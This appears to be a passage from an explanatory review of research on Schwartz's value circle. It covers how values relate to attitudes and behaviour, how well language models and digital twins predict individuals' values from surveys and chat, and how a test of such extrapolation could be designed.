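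Three of the four studies used centered scores, so any rise in one value had to be balanced by falls in others. Bardi and colleagues reply that centering doesn't determine which values fall, and they found a similar pattern in the Australian study, which used uncentered scores. These results are therefore some of the better evidence that the conflicts don't come only from how researchers process the ratings. But they are still correlations across people, based on changes in values instead of levels. The two main dimensions explained only 33 to 36 percent of the variance in those changes, so most of the change in people's scores did not follow the circle.

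If Anna's tradition score rose over the next two years, the best guess would be that her stimulation score had fallen a little, but she could easily be an exception. Major events in her life would be a useful sign that her old answers were out of date. Among the Australian adults, a score for major events, such as the death of a spouse, correlated .25 with the overall amount of change in their values, but it did not predict the direction of that change. Tradition was the only value whose amount of change was clearly related to such events, and it rose for some people and fell for others.

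## How well values predict attitudes and behaviour

Anna's questionnaire scores describe what she cares about in general. To predict whether she welcomes immigrants or goes to church on Sunday, a researcher also needs to know how strongly values correlate with attitudes and behaviour.

Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from self-reports, in which people state how often they do something. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* describes how some researchers also ask partners or peers, and others observe behaviour directly, for example in a game that gives participants a chance to be generous. Observation is much rarer. In *Attitudes and Values*, a review of the field, Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) knew of no study that had examined the whole path from values through attitudes to behaviour using actual rather than self-reported behaviour.

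### Values and attitudes

Hanel and colleagues report that people who value universalism more tend to have warmer attitudes towards immigrants, while people who value conservation more tend to have cooler ones. They also describe a survey that asked 922 Americans 27 political questions, on topics from prayer in schools to the minimum wage. The answers varied along two dimensions. Compassion versus competition matched the circle's broad opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and moral regulation versus individual freedom matched the one between conservation and openness.

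Boer and Fischer found a similar division in a 2013 meta-analysis. According to the summary in Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality*, attitudes about care and fairness relate to whether people focus on themselves or on others. Political and religious attitudes, which involve authority and moral purity, relate to whether people favour openness or conservation. Attitudes towards one's own group are harder to predict from values alone, because they depend as much on the country as on people's motives.

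Given these results, Anna's high scores on tradition and obedience make her more likely to hold religious attitudes and less likely to view immigration warmly. The strength of these links depends partly on where she lives. Boer and Fischer found that values and attitudes tend to go together more closely in countries where people follow social norms less strictly. Other research found a stronger link between universalism and attitudes to immigrants in Western Europe than in the post-communist east.

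Experiments suggest that values can change attitudes. In one that Hanel and colleagues describe, a message attacking the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than a message attacking affirmative action itself. But people also choose values to justify opinions they already hold. Supporters of abortion access often appeal to freedom and opponents to the sanctity of life, and some of them probably had the opinion first. A prediction can succeed whichever came first, as long as the value and the opinion are correlated.

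Values are usually linked less directly to behaviour than to attitudes. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes research in which values predicted attitudes to natural foods, and those attitudes predicted shopping preferences. In another study, people's values predicted which of two courses of action they chose in imaginary situations, but not once the researchers took account of how attractive each person found the options.

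Each step from value to attitude to behaviour weakens the prediction. If a value correlates .5 with an attitude, the attitude correlates .5 with a behaviour, and the value affects the behaviour only through that attitude, then the value correlates .25 (.5 × .5) with the behaviour.

### Why some values show more than others

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared all ten values with common, recurring behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately linked, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. The behaviours also formed much the same circle as the values.

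Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide some of the links between values and behaviour. Nearly everyone is under pressure to help their family and obey the rules, whether or not they care much about benevolence or conformity. Few people feel similar pressure to go skydiving, so those who do it probably want to.

A norm that nearly everyone follows can lower the correlation between a value and a behaviour, even when the value perfectly predicts who follows the norm. Suppose that 95 of 100 people look after a sick relative, and the five who don't are the five who value benevolence least. If benevolence scores follow a bell curve, they correlate only .47 with helping, because helping varies so little from person to person. If only the top half helped, the correlation would be .80.

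A gender difference also fits the explanation. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors* cites research in which values were much more closely linked to empathy in men than in women, who face more pressure to be empathetic.

But *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* tested whether the links were weaker for values that people rated as more important on average, or for behaviours that were more common, and found no significant relationship in either case. The test was weak because it compared only 19 values, so a rank correlation had to reach about .46 to be significant. Still, some of the results differ strikingly from Bardi and Schwartz's.

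| Value | Link in Bardi and Schwartz | Correlation in southwest China |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Strong | .66 |
| Power | Moderate | .62 (over people), .74 (over resources) |
| Hedonism | Moderate | .33 |
| Self-direction | Moderate | .39 (thought), .07 (action) |
| Achievement | Marginal | .79 |

Achievement went from one of the weakest links to one of the strongest. The Chinese correlations also look too high for ordinary questionnaire scores. If the value and behaviour scores both had a reliability of .72, the average for the 19 values, they could not be expected to correlate above .72. The correlations were therefore probably corrected for measurement error, and raw scores would predict behaviour less well. A researcher who wants to know which of Anna's values will show in her behaviour should check how values and behaviour correlate in Anna's country.

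### Remembered acts and acts recorded as they happened

Researchers in this tradition usually choose behaviours because they seem to express a value, which makes a link more likely to be found. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) instead used a general list of 209 everyday acts, such as washing dishes, reading poetry and gambling. The researchers asked 703 Polish people how often they had done each act in the past year, and gave them the PVQ-RR about two weeks later. They centred the value scores and adjusted the correlations for age and gender.

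Most of the correlations were weak. Tradition correlated .36 with saying a blessing at a meal and .33 with going to church. Independence of thought correlated .32 with buying a book, and hedonism .26 with getting drunk. For each of the 19 values, Skimina and colleagues picked the ten acts with the strongest correlations. The average of those ten correlations, ignoring their signs, ranged from .11 for caring to .27 for tradition and independence of thought. When they added the ten acts together, the total correlated between .25 and .45 with the value, averaging .32.

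Adding acts together helps because the accidents that affect one act, such as a church closing for repairs, partly cancel out. But picking the best ten acts from the same data makes values look more strongly linked to behaviour than they are. With 703 people, correlations between a value and unrelated acts would typically differ from zero by about .04. The ten largest of 209 such correlations would average about .09, so the .11 for caring is barely better than chance. Adding together ten acts that correlated with caring only by chance would give a correlation of about .25, not far below the .31 the study found. The results for tradition are well beyond what chance could produce.

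The churchgoing figures also create a problem for extrapolation, because they do not follow a smooth curve around the circle. On such a curve, the values on either side of tradition would predict churchgoing almost as well as tradition does, but societal security correlated only .15 with it and obedience to rules .11. Together they could explain only about 3 percent of the differences in churchgoing, compared with 11 percent for tradition alone. Hedonism, on the far side of the circle, predicted churchgoing better than either, with a correlation of −.20. Independence of thought and independence of action are neighbours too, but buying a book correlated .32 with the first and only .06 with the second. A predictor who knows Anna's other values but not her score on tradition may therefore lose much of the information about whether she goes to church.

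For a second study, Skimina and colleagues reanalysed data from the 374 people whose freely chosen actions had followed the circle. Seven times a day for a week, these people had reported in a phone app what they had done in the past 15 minutes and how important nine goals had been to them. From 9,416 freely chosen acts, the researchers picked out those for which someone had rated a goal unusually high. Enjoyment received 49 percent of these high ratings for watching television, achievement received 43 percent for preparing for school, and avoiding danger received 44 percent for travelling in a vehicle.

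Those percentages can't be compared with the correlations for remembered acts, because they link an activity to what mattered to someone at that moment, not to what the person values in general. The activity may also have brought the goal to mind. Sitting in a moving car, for example, makes people think about safety, even if they rarely care about it otherwise. So the second study helps more with guessing what matters to someone who is driving than with guessing from their values whether they will drive.

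Participants also understood some goals differently than the researchers had intended. For example, the researchers used "gain some advantage for yourself" to measure the pursuit of wealth, but participants rated it highly for eating and sleeping.

Forgetting would make the link between values and behaviour look weaker than it is, and recording acts as they happen reduces such memory errors. But both studies still rely on self-reports. Someone who likes to appear adventurous can exaggerate both on the values questionnaire and when reporting what they did, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

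### What the correlations mean for one person

The table applies four of the results for remembered acts to individuals. It uses the same ranking formula as before, again assumes bell-shaped scores, and treats all the correlations as positive. The last column is for someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the value, which is higher than about 84 percent of people.

| Result | Correlation | Variance explained | Two people ranked correctly | Chance that a high scorer does more than average |
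|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical act among the best ten for caring | .11 | 1% | 54% | 54% |
| Typical act among the best ten for tradition | .27 | 7% | 59% | 61% |
| Ten acts combined, average value | .32 | 10% | 60% | 63% |
| Ten acts combined, tradition | .45 | 20% | 65% | 69% |

Suppose Anna is the high scorer on tradition. If we took a typical act among the ten most closely linked to tradition and predicted that she does it more often than average, we would be right about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. A prediction about all ten acts combined would still be wrong about three times in ten. These are favourable cases. For most of the 209 acts, knowing somebody's values would hardly help.

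### Why the links are weak

**Circumstances determine much of what people do.** In the phone study, participants described 4,254 of their 13,873 acts, or 31 percent, as imposed by someone else or by the situation. Freely chosen acts also depend on opportunity, since people can help a friend only when the friend needs help.

Practical obstacles also matter more as the time to act gets closer. In the experiments in *When values matter*, values predicted what people intended to do in the distant future, while feasibility predicted what they intended to do soon. Anna may agree in January to help at a church festival in August, then decide the night before whether to go based on the bus timetable. These experiments measured intentions, not behaviour.

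**Several values can affect the same act.** In the phone study, people linked 14 of the 17 most common kinds of activity to at least two values, sometimes on opposite sides of the circle. For example, they linked creative hobbies both to caring for others and to outdoing them, perhaps because some sang in a choir and others competed. If half the singers sing for their friends and half sing to win, the two motives can cancel out, so singing may correlate with neither value even though each singer has a clear reason.

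Using more of the profile gives a limited improvement in prediction when a behaviour correlates positively with some values and negatively with others. Getting drunk correlated .26 with hedonism and −.19 with obedience to rules. If the two values were unrelated, they would together explain about 10 percent of the differences in how often people get drunk, compared with 7 percent for hedonism alone. The real gain would be smaller, because people who rank one of these values high tend to rank the other low, so the two scores partly overlap.

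**People apply the same value to different things.** Hanel and colleagues describe a study that asked people in Brazil, India and Britain to think of situations in which various values mattered. For equality, some thought of treating all children alike, some of equal pay for women and men, and some of ending racism. Within each country, it was rare for more than half of the participants to give the same example for a value. Two people with identical equality scores may therefore have different causes in mind, and a campaign for equal pay may attract only one of them.

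These personal connections also affect attitudes. In a 1994 study by Maio and Olson, values predicted attitudes to a social event only among people whose attitudes expressed their values. A conversation may reveal such a connection, but a universalism score does not. If Anna mentions that she thinks of tradition mainly as cooking her grandmother's recipes, that may predict whether she goes to church better than a more precise tradition score would.

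### When a value matters a great deal

Weak correlations can be useful for comparing groups. The Values Project (2023), which has surveyed Australians about their values, summed up the links with behaviour as "Low correlations, but meaningful differences". At a correlation of .32, about 68 percent of people in the top fifth on a value do the behaviour more than average, compared with 32 percent in the bottom fifth. A charity choosing a thousand people to write to would benefit from knowing about this difference, even though it would be wrong about hundreds of them.

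The average correlation may also hide differences between people. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought*, found that the link between a value and self-reported behaviour was stronger among people who considered the value highly important than among those who considered it unimportant. This held both for behaviours chosen to express a value and for behaviours that circumstances limit heavily, such as spending on clothes and shoes.

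This means that differences in how much people value tradition matter more for churchgoing among those who already care about it. That is a stronger claim than saying that people who value tradition more go to church more. For example, two people who rate tradition at 2 and 3 may both stay at home every Sunday, while someone who rates it at 5 may go at Christmas and someone who rates it at 6 may go every week.

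Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior*, found that the pattern lasts. In samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults, they related people's values to behaviours that express those values one and two years later. Highly important values correlated significantly more strongly with later behaviour than less important ones did. The same was true when they related tradition and universalism to charitable donations. Donations are a more concrete test than describing oneself as generous in general terms, though a reported donation is still a self-report.

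The time gap makes these results more convincing, because a passing mood can't easily affect answers given two years apart. But a statistically significant difference can be small. If a sample of 2,333 were split into people who care more and less about a value, a difference of about .08 between the two groups' correlations would be significant. If the correlations were .32 and .40, the chance of ranking two people correctly would rise only from 60 to 63 percent.

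People who care little about a value can be easy to predict even when the value correlates only weakly with their behaviour. If none of them ever goes to church, for example, their tradition scores can't correlate with churchgoing, but the prediction that they won't go is always right. The correlation measures how well the value distinguishes between people within the group, not how often predictions about them are wrong.

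These findings are compatible with Bardi and Schwartz's, in which benevolence had one of the weakest links to behaviour despite being among the values people rate highest. Bardi and Schwartz compared different values, whereas Lee and colleagues compared people who gave the same value different importance. Benevolence can therefore have a weak link to behaviour overall and a stronger one among the people who care about it most.

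Behaviour should therefore be easiest to predict when a person considers a value very important and norms and circumstances leave them free to act on it. For Anna, this makes tradition the best value to start with, and religious practice a better behaviour to predict than kindness to her family.

It also makes extrapolation harder. A predictor without her tradition score has to estimate it, and the most accurate estimates stay closer to the average than people's real scores do. Even in the best case from the cosine model, where predicted and actual scores correlate .68, people two standard deviations above average on a hidden value would on average get an estimate only 0.9 standard deviations above. The predictor would tend to underestimate a hidden value most in the people whose behaviour that value could help to predict.

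## How well AI models predict a person's values

A language model doesn't need the circle to guess what somebody values. It can draw on what people have written about religion, money and family, and researchers can give it any information about a person that fits into text. The first large test of how well this works came from Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*

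### Predicting survey answers from other survey answers

Jiang and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion, trust and morality. They turned the possible answers to 253 questions into statements such as "I feel very secure these days." For each of 800 people, they gave a model up to 200 statements the person had chosen and had it predict which statement the person would choose for each of 39 other questions. Respondents had answered 242 questions on average, so 200 statements covered nearly all of a typical person's answers outside those 39 questions.

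The test had a coarse version, which merged answers on the same side of a question, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", and a fine version, which kept them separate.

| Method | Correct, coarse answers | Correct, fine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
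| The world's most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Vote among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small model trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Given 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o was less accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models on the coarse version, scored 64.7 percent, also just below that rule.

A person's answers improved GPT-4o's predictions, raising its coarse score by almost nine points. But with no information about the person, it was ten points less accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Much of its error therefore came from wrong predictions about how people usually answer.

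The vote among similar respondents shows how much more could be predicted from a person's answers. This method finds the people whose answers best match the person's and predicts their most common answer to the hidden question. It requires data but no understanding of values. Here it could search about 92,000 other respondents. With only 1,600 to search, it scored 70.4 percent on the coarse version.

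GPT-4o scored 60.3 percent with demographic facts alone, about the same as with 50 of the person's answers (60.6 percent). On the fine version, demographic facts helped it more than 200 answers did. The answers apparently helped GPT-4o tell which side a person was on, but not how strongly the person felt.

Accuracy also varied widely by topic. The next table gives GPT-4o's coarse scores for seven of the 13 topics.

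| Topic | Told nothing about the person | Given 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% |
| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Trust and social ties | 53.9% | 71.8% |
| Ethical values and norms | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Postmaterialism | 34.7% | 30.0% |

Models scored highest on happiness, although seeing the person's other answers didn't help at all. Most people give similar answers about their own happiness, so a model can do well by knowing the usual ones. Those other answers helped most on religion, probably because people's religious answers are closely correlated. Somebody who prays every day almost certainly believes in God, so a model that sees the first answer can easily guess the second.

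The postmaterialism questions come closest to the conflicts between values that the circle describes. They ask people to choose between national goals such as keeping order and protecting free speech, much as the circle places security opposite self-direction. Giving GPT-4o 200 of a person's other answers made it slightly worse at predicting these choices.

Jiang and colleagues found that, of all regions, a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, was most accurate for people in Oceania and least accurate for those in South America. The respondents from Oceania were all New Zealanders, and their answers clustered around the same options, which made them easier to predict. A gap in accuracy between regions can therefore reflect how similar people's answers are, as well as how much the model has learned about them.

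The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on other respondents' answers, which raised its coarse score from 54.3 to 74.7 percent, ahead of GPT-4o and slightly ahead of the vote among similar respondents. Versions trained on one continent usually did best or second best there, but a version trained on all the continents matched or beat the regional versions everywhere. Before this training, the model lacked information about which answers go together in this survey, and the circle provides the same kind of information about values.

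### Digital twins of real people

Researchers now use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers as a particular person. Many of them use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions.

Recent digital twins appear to do better than GPT-4o did. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and reached 78.8 percent accuracy on 183 hidden questions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six models on Twin-2K-500 and found accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 percent.

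Such figures mean little without a baseline, because even random answers score well on the measure that studies of Twin-2K-500 usually use. This measure is based on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin gets 83 percent for that question.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful baselines in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked their digital twins the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes and 1,784 different participants in total. The last column uses the earlier ranking formula for bell-shaped scores.

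| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers | Two people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | .197 | 56% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | .145 | 55% |
| Nothing | 73.4% | .080 | 53% |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | .001 | 50% |

With answers to over 500 questions, the twins were only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model given no information about the person. Their accuracy differed by 0.2 points from that of a model given 14 demographic facts, which could easily be chance. The answers improved the correlation more, but a correlation of .197 still explains only 4 percent of the differences between people. The model given no information had a correlation of .080, presumably because some studies gave participants different versions of a question and each twin was shown the same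 version as the person it simulated.

These correlations compare different people's answers to the same question. Researchers can also correlate a twin's answers with one person's answers across many questions, which usually gives a much higher figure. Suppose Anna rates kindness 6, success 4 and power 2, while Ben rates them 5, 4 and 1. If a model predicts 5, 4 and 2 for both, its predictions correlate almost perfectly with each person's ratings, even though they don't capture any difference between Anna and Ben.

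Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier, more encouraging twin study had correlated answers across questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann report a correlation of .590, which would be far better than .197 if they calculated it across people, but unremarkable if across questions.

Zhang and Ma found that the twins' answers followed the real ones fairly well within one person. Across people, most correlations were below .30, and for about half of the 17 tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Newer models did not clearly do better. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects from psychology experiments, compared with seven for an older DeepSeek model, but it predicted individuals' answers slightly less accurately. None of these were the strongest models available in late 2026, and those might do better.

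A twin that does poorly on Peng and colleagues' tasks might still predict a withheld value. The other values in a questionnaire are closely related to the withheld one, while answers about personality and spending are only distantly related to opinions about hiring algorithms. Zhang and Ma found that relevance matters more than quantity. When they predicted answers to a personality test, giving the model only the most relevant questions worked nearly as well as giving it everything. Likewise, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that more personal context is not enough by itself.

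Kinzinger and Hartmann's models were also more accurate with a person's raw answers than with a written summary of them. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), earlier researchers had found the same with Twin-2K-500, though summarising interviews had barely reduced accuracy. A value profile is also a summary, because it reduces 57 answers to 19 scores. A model asked about Anna's hidden values might therefore do better with her 54 visible answers than with the scores calculated from them.

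### Inferring values from a month of chat

People talk to AI models more often than they give them completed questionnaires. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. The average error was often low, but in many cases only because the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. GPT-4 showed the most convincing evidence of detecting individual differences, but only on some traits.

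*AI and My Values* ran this kind of test with Schwartz's values. Its 20 participants, aged 20 to 29, came from the researchers' own networks and represented 15 cultural identities. Each chatted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, in about eight sessions over roughly three and a half weeks, sending 159 messages on average. Day's instructions told it to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. The participants also completed the 57-question PVQ-RR, and a language model then answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats.

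The model matched 30.1 percent of the answers exactly and was within one point on 63.6 percent. The study did not compare it with a fixed guess, which could do as well or better. For example, if answers to a question followed a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, always guessing 4 would be within one point 75 percent of the time.

It did report weighted kappa, which corrects for this and counts larger misses more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than shuffling the model's answers among the participants would produce. The table gives 11 of the 19 values.

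| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | .37 |
| Not upsetting people | 30.2% | 57.1% | .37 |
| Caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | .33 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | .15 |
| Obedience to rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | .12 |
| Control of resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 |
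| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | .07 |
| Independence of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 |

Kappa averages .25 across all 19 values, so the chats contained some information about individuals. The order of the values in the table is uncertain because each value has only about 60 answers.

The model's predictions for independence of thought show that closeness can be misleading. Three-quarters of them were within one point of the participant's score, but they did not show which participants cared more about the value. No predictor could have done well, because participants' own three answers about the value barely agreed with each other (a reliability of .18).

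Anna's three highest values are tradition, obedience to rules and societal security, and all three are near the bottom of the table. One reason is that people rarely discuss them in casual conversation. One participant rated societal security 5, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature 6 and also got a 2, although he had talked about meditation and expected the model to make the connection. The model also used some poor evidence, giving one participant a low score for wanting wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

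The model sometimes predicted values correctly from indirect evidence. It correctly gave another participant a 5 for societal security based on his interest in strategy games, law school and the risks of AI.

The circle suggests that if a person has said nothing about societal security but a lot about neighbouring values, such as tradition and obeying rules, a model should give more weight to those statements than to the silence. The study did not test whether adding this rule would improve the model's answers.

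Participants also compared two charts of their values, one from their questionnaire and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire chart represented them better. If everyone had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked that chart only about 2% of the time. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one said they had misread some of the survey questions, and another thought that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

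In another part of the study, the model wrote replies to new questions on a participant's behalf, and the participant rated each reply from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On a question about wealth and the duties of the rich, replies based on the participant's 19 value scores averaged 4.85, those based on the chats 4.80, and those based on random values 3.55. On questions that participants wrote themselves, the averages were 4.62 for value scores, 4.83 for chats and 3.70 for random values.

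This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can extend a value profile to new questions. But random values are an easy baseline because few real people have them, and a profile of the average 23-year-old would have been harder to beat. The ratings also combined agreement with a reply's content and recognition of its style. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a model's output can be plausible and personal but still fail to match the person's actual answers.

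### What the circle adds when a model reads text

To infer a person's values from conversation, a model must first recognise the values their words express. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, asking which of Schwartz's ten values each text expressed. The models named the right value first 68 percent of the time and included it in their top three 89 percent of the time. The task is hard for people too. Two human annotators chose the same value for only 62 percent of the texts.

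When the models were wrong, they usually predicted a value next to the correct one on the circle. These neighbours accounted for 51 percent of the errors, compared with 24 percent expected from how often the models used each label. Opposite values accounted for 6 percent, compared with an expected 11 percent. The models therefore reflect much of the circle's order, even though no one described it to them.

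Some confusions ran mainly in one direction. The models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5 percent of cases but made the reverse mistake in only 2.9 percent. They labelled tradition as conformity in 13.7 percent of cases, and the reverse in 2.3 percent. A model reading Anna's messages might therefore label her as obedient when she was expressing respect for custom.

In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested whether building the circle into a system helps it recognize values. They trained a small language model to label sentences from news articles and political manifestos with any of the 19 values, and added the circle in two ways.

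First, they changed the training to penalize the model more for predicting values far from the correct one on the circle. This barely changed the results, and a circle with the values in random order worked just as well.

Second, they adjusted the trained model's final choice of labels without changing the model itself. The adjustment favoured pairs of neighbouring values and discouraged pairs of opposites, and it changed the labels of about 2.5 percent of the sentences. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chosen labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system finds. Averaged over the 19 values, it was .293 before the adjustment and .294 after. But the labels fitted the circle better, as a measure that rises when mistakes conflict with the circle fell from .563 to .548. Replacing the circle with the random ring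 or a map of which labels usually occur together produced almost no such improvement.

Using the true order of the values made the system's output more consistent with Schwartz's theory but not noticeably more accurate. The F1 score could have risen, but it was unlikely to fall much because Yeste and Rosso had chosen settings that preserved it in earlier checks.

They also described the circle in the instructions to a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. The model then assigned more values to each sentence, an average of 1.50 instead of 1.07. Its mistakes fitted the circle better, but its F1 score fell slightly, from .243 to .240.

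Other information about values did improve accuracy. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), the same two researchers added short definitions and explanations of how similar values differ. Placing this material directly in the input helped every kind of model they tried. Showing the whole article instead of one sentence helped the small trained models but did not consistently help the large general ones. Larger models were not reliably better. For recognising values, explaining how similar values such as caring and universal concern differ seems more useful than explaining where they sit on the circle.

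Recognising a value in a sentence is also a different task from knowing what the writer values. A journalist can describe a call for tighter border security without agreeing with it. Yeste and Rosso warn against treating the value labels assigned to sentences as evidence of what a person believes.

### A circle inside a language model

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle inside models. They collected a model's replies to real users' questions and separated the replies that expressed a given value, such as benevolence, from those that did not. For each group, they averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents the value. They did this for each of the ten values, with and without an instruction to prioritise it, and extracted what the two resulting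 directions had in common.

These directions affect what the model writes. When Han and colleagues added a value's direction to Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity, the model's own score for that value on Schwartz's questionnaire rose by about two points on the six-point scale.

In the same model, two dimensions captured 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten directions. If the directions had been unrelated and equally long, two dimensions would have captured about 22 percent. On a flat map, the arrangement of the values matched Schwartz's circle strongly for the four broad groups of values, and less strongly but still better than chance for the ten separate values.

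The model probably learned this arrangement from text. People often write about loyalty and kindness together, or about ambition and status, so a model that learns which ideas go together can reproduce much of the circle without training on Schwartz's work. It may also have learned the circle from descriptions of his theory, which are widely available online, and the experiment can't separate the two sources.

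But a model that has learned the circle can't necessarily predict an individual's values. In the cosine formula, the arrangement inside the model corresponds only to the angles of the values, which are the same for everybody, and contains no information about Anna's own curve. If the model has no other information about her, it has to predict the same profile for her as for anyone else, even if its circle is perfect.

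In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, one model, Gemma-4-31B, reproduced the textbook grouping of questions into five personality traits however much information the prompt included about the people it simulated, even if it included only the task. But the model's predictions of a person's answers were much less accurate without relevant information about that person.

A model with no information about a person may also fall back on its own values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using ten scores based on Schwartz's values. Most models differed more from the country closest to them than any two countries differed from each other. The leading commercial models tended to resemble a type of person, about a tenth of the human respondents, who values stimulation, power and self-direction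 highly.

That might help explain why the model in *AI and My Values* overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. The chats might also explain it, since people in their early twenties probably talk more about their plans than about their ancestors' customs. Either bias would make predictions of Anna's values less accurate.

### Are predicted profiles too tidy?

A model that fills gaps with textbook knowledge of the circle should predict profiles that match the theory too closely. Suppose a model identified everyone's curve exactly and took every score from it. Its predictions would lack the 40 percent of the variance that doesn't follow the curve, so neighbouring values would correlate .90, compared with .54 in the version of the cosine model that matched the European data. Every predicted profile would also fit the circle perfectly, whereas about a third of Europeans fit none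 of the ideal profiles.

The best evidence that AI twins give tidier answers than the people they imitate comes from personality tests. Zhang and Ma found that more than half of the questions differed between twins and people in how strongly they were linked to the trait they measure, and the link was often stronger in the twins. They also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's, as did Peng and colleagues.

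An unsure predictor should stay close to the average, as the shrunken prediction for Anna's self-enhancement did, so reduced variety is not always a fault. If a twin's answers correlate .20 with the person's, the average squared error is smallest when the twins' answers vary only a fifth as much as people's. Reduced variety becomes a problem when researchers treat the predictions as real answers. They could find a very clear circle in thousands of simulated questionnaires without learning anything about people.

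The evidence on Schwartz's own questionnaire is mixed. In *AI and My Values*, the model's three answers about a value agreed with each other better than the participants' did for eight of the 19 values, including all three kinds of universalism. But the model was much less consistent about personal security, and its answers about control of resources contradicted each other, with a reliability of −.12 compared with .60 for the participants. The study did not report whether the model's profiles as a whole fitted the circle better than the participants' own.

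The most direct test would be to hide one of a person's Schwartz scores, ask a model to predict it from the others, and compare the model's prediction with the one the circle implies. Nobody seems to have published this test, but the necessary data exist. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, collected complete answers to the 57-item questionnaire from 959 Americans. They used a varied subset of 152 profiles to tailor a model's advice to each person's values, and found that naming the values most relevant to a question worked better than supplying the whole profile.

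The model's instructions were based on each person's measured scores, so it had no hidden values to predict. But 959 profiles would be enough to test such predictions if some scores were withheld. If the circle reached its best-case correlation of .68 with the withheld scores, sampling error would typically shift that correlation by only about .02, so even a modest advantage for the model would be detectable.

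## How to test whether an AI extrapolates values

Most of the work in designing such a test is ruling out ways a model could score well without learning anything about the person.

### Collecting the answers

Each participant fills in the 57-item PVQ-RR twice, about four weeks apart. The model receives answers from the first survey and predicts hidden answers from the second. Four weeks gives people time to forget their answers, but few will have changed their values by then.

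The repeat answers measure the reliability ceiling. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested language models on a Taiwanese election survey and acknowledged that they had no repeat answers. They cite an earlier study that did, in which simulated Americans built from two-hour interviews were 85 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers.

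Using two surveys also removes the effect of a passing mood. Someone in a generous mood may rate everything a little higher, which makes the hidden answers from the same sitting easier to predict.

Participants also have a half-hour conversation about their lives. This gives the model evidence about them that a statistical rule based only on ratings can't use.

### Hiding a value completely

The PVQ-RR has three questions about stimulation, and the researcher has to hide all three. At the questionnaire's average reliability of .70, two answers about the same value correlate about .44, so a model given two of them could guess the third almost without using the circle. Ku and colleagues deliberately left related questions visible. For example, their models had two other answers about institutional trust when predicting a person's trust in the executive branch. That is a reasonable way to test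 whether a model can fill gaps in a survey, but it is too easy to test extrapolation.

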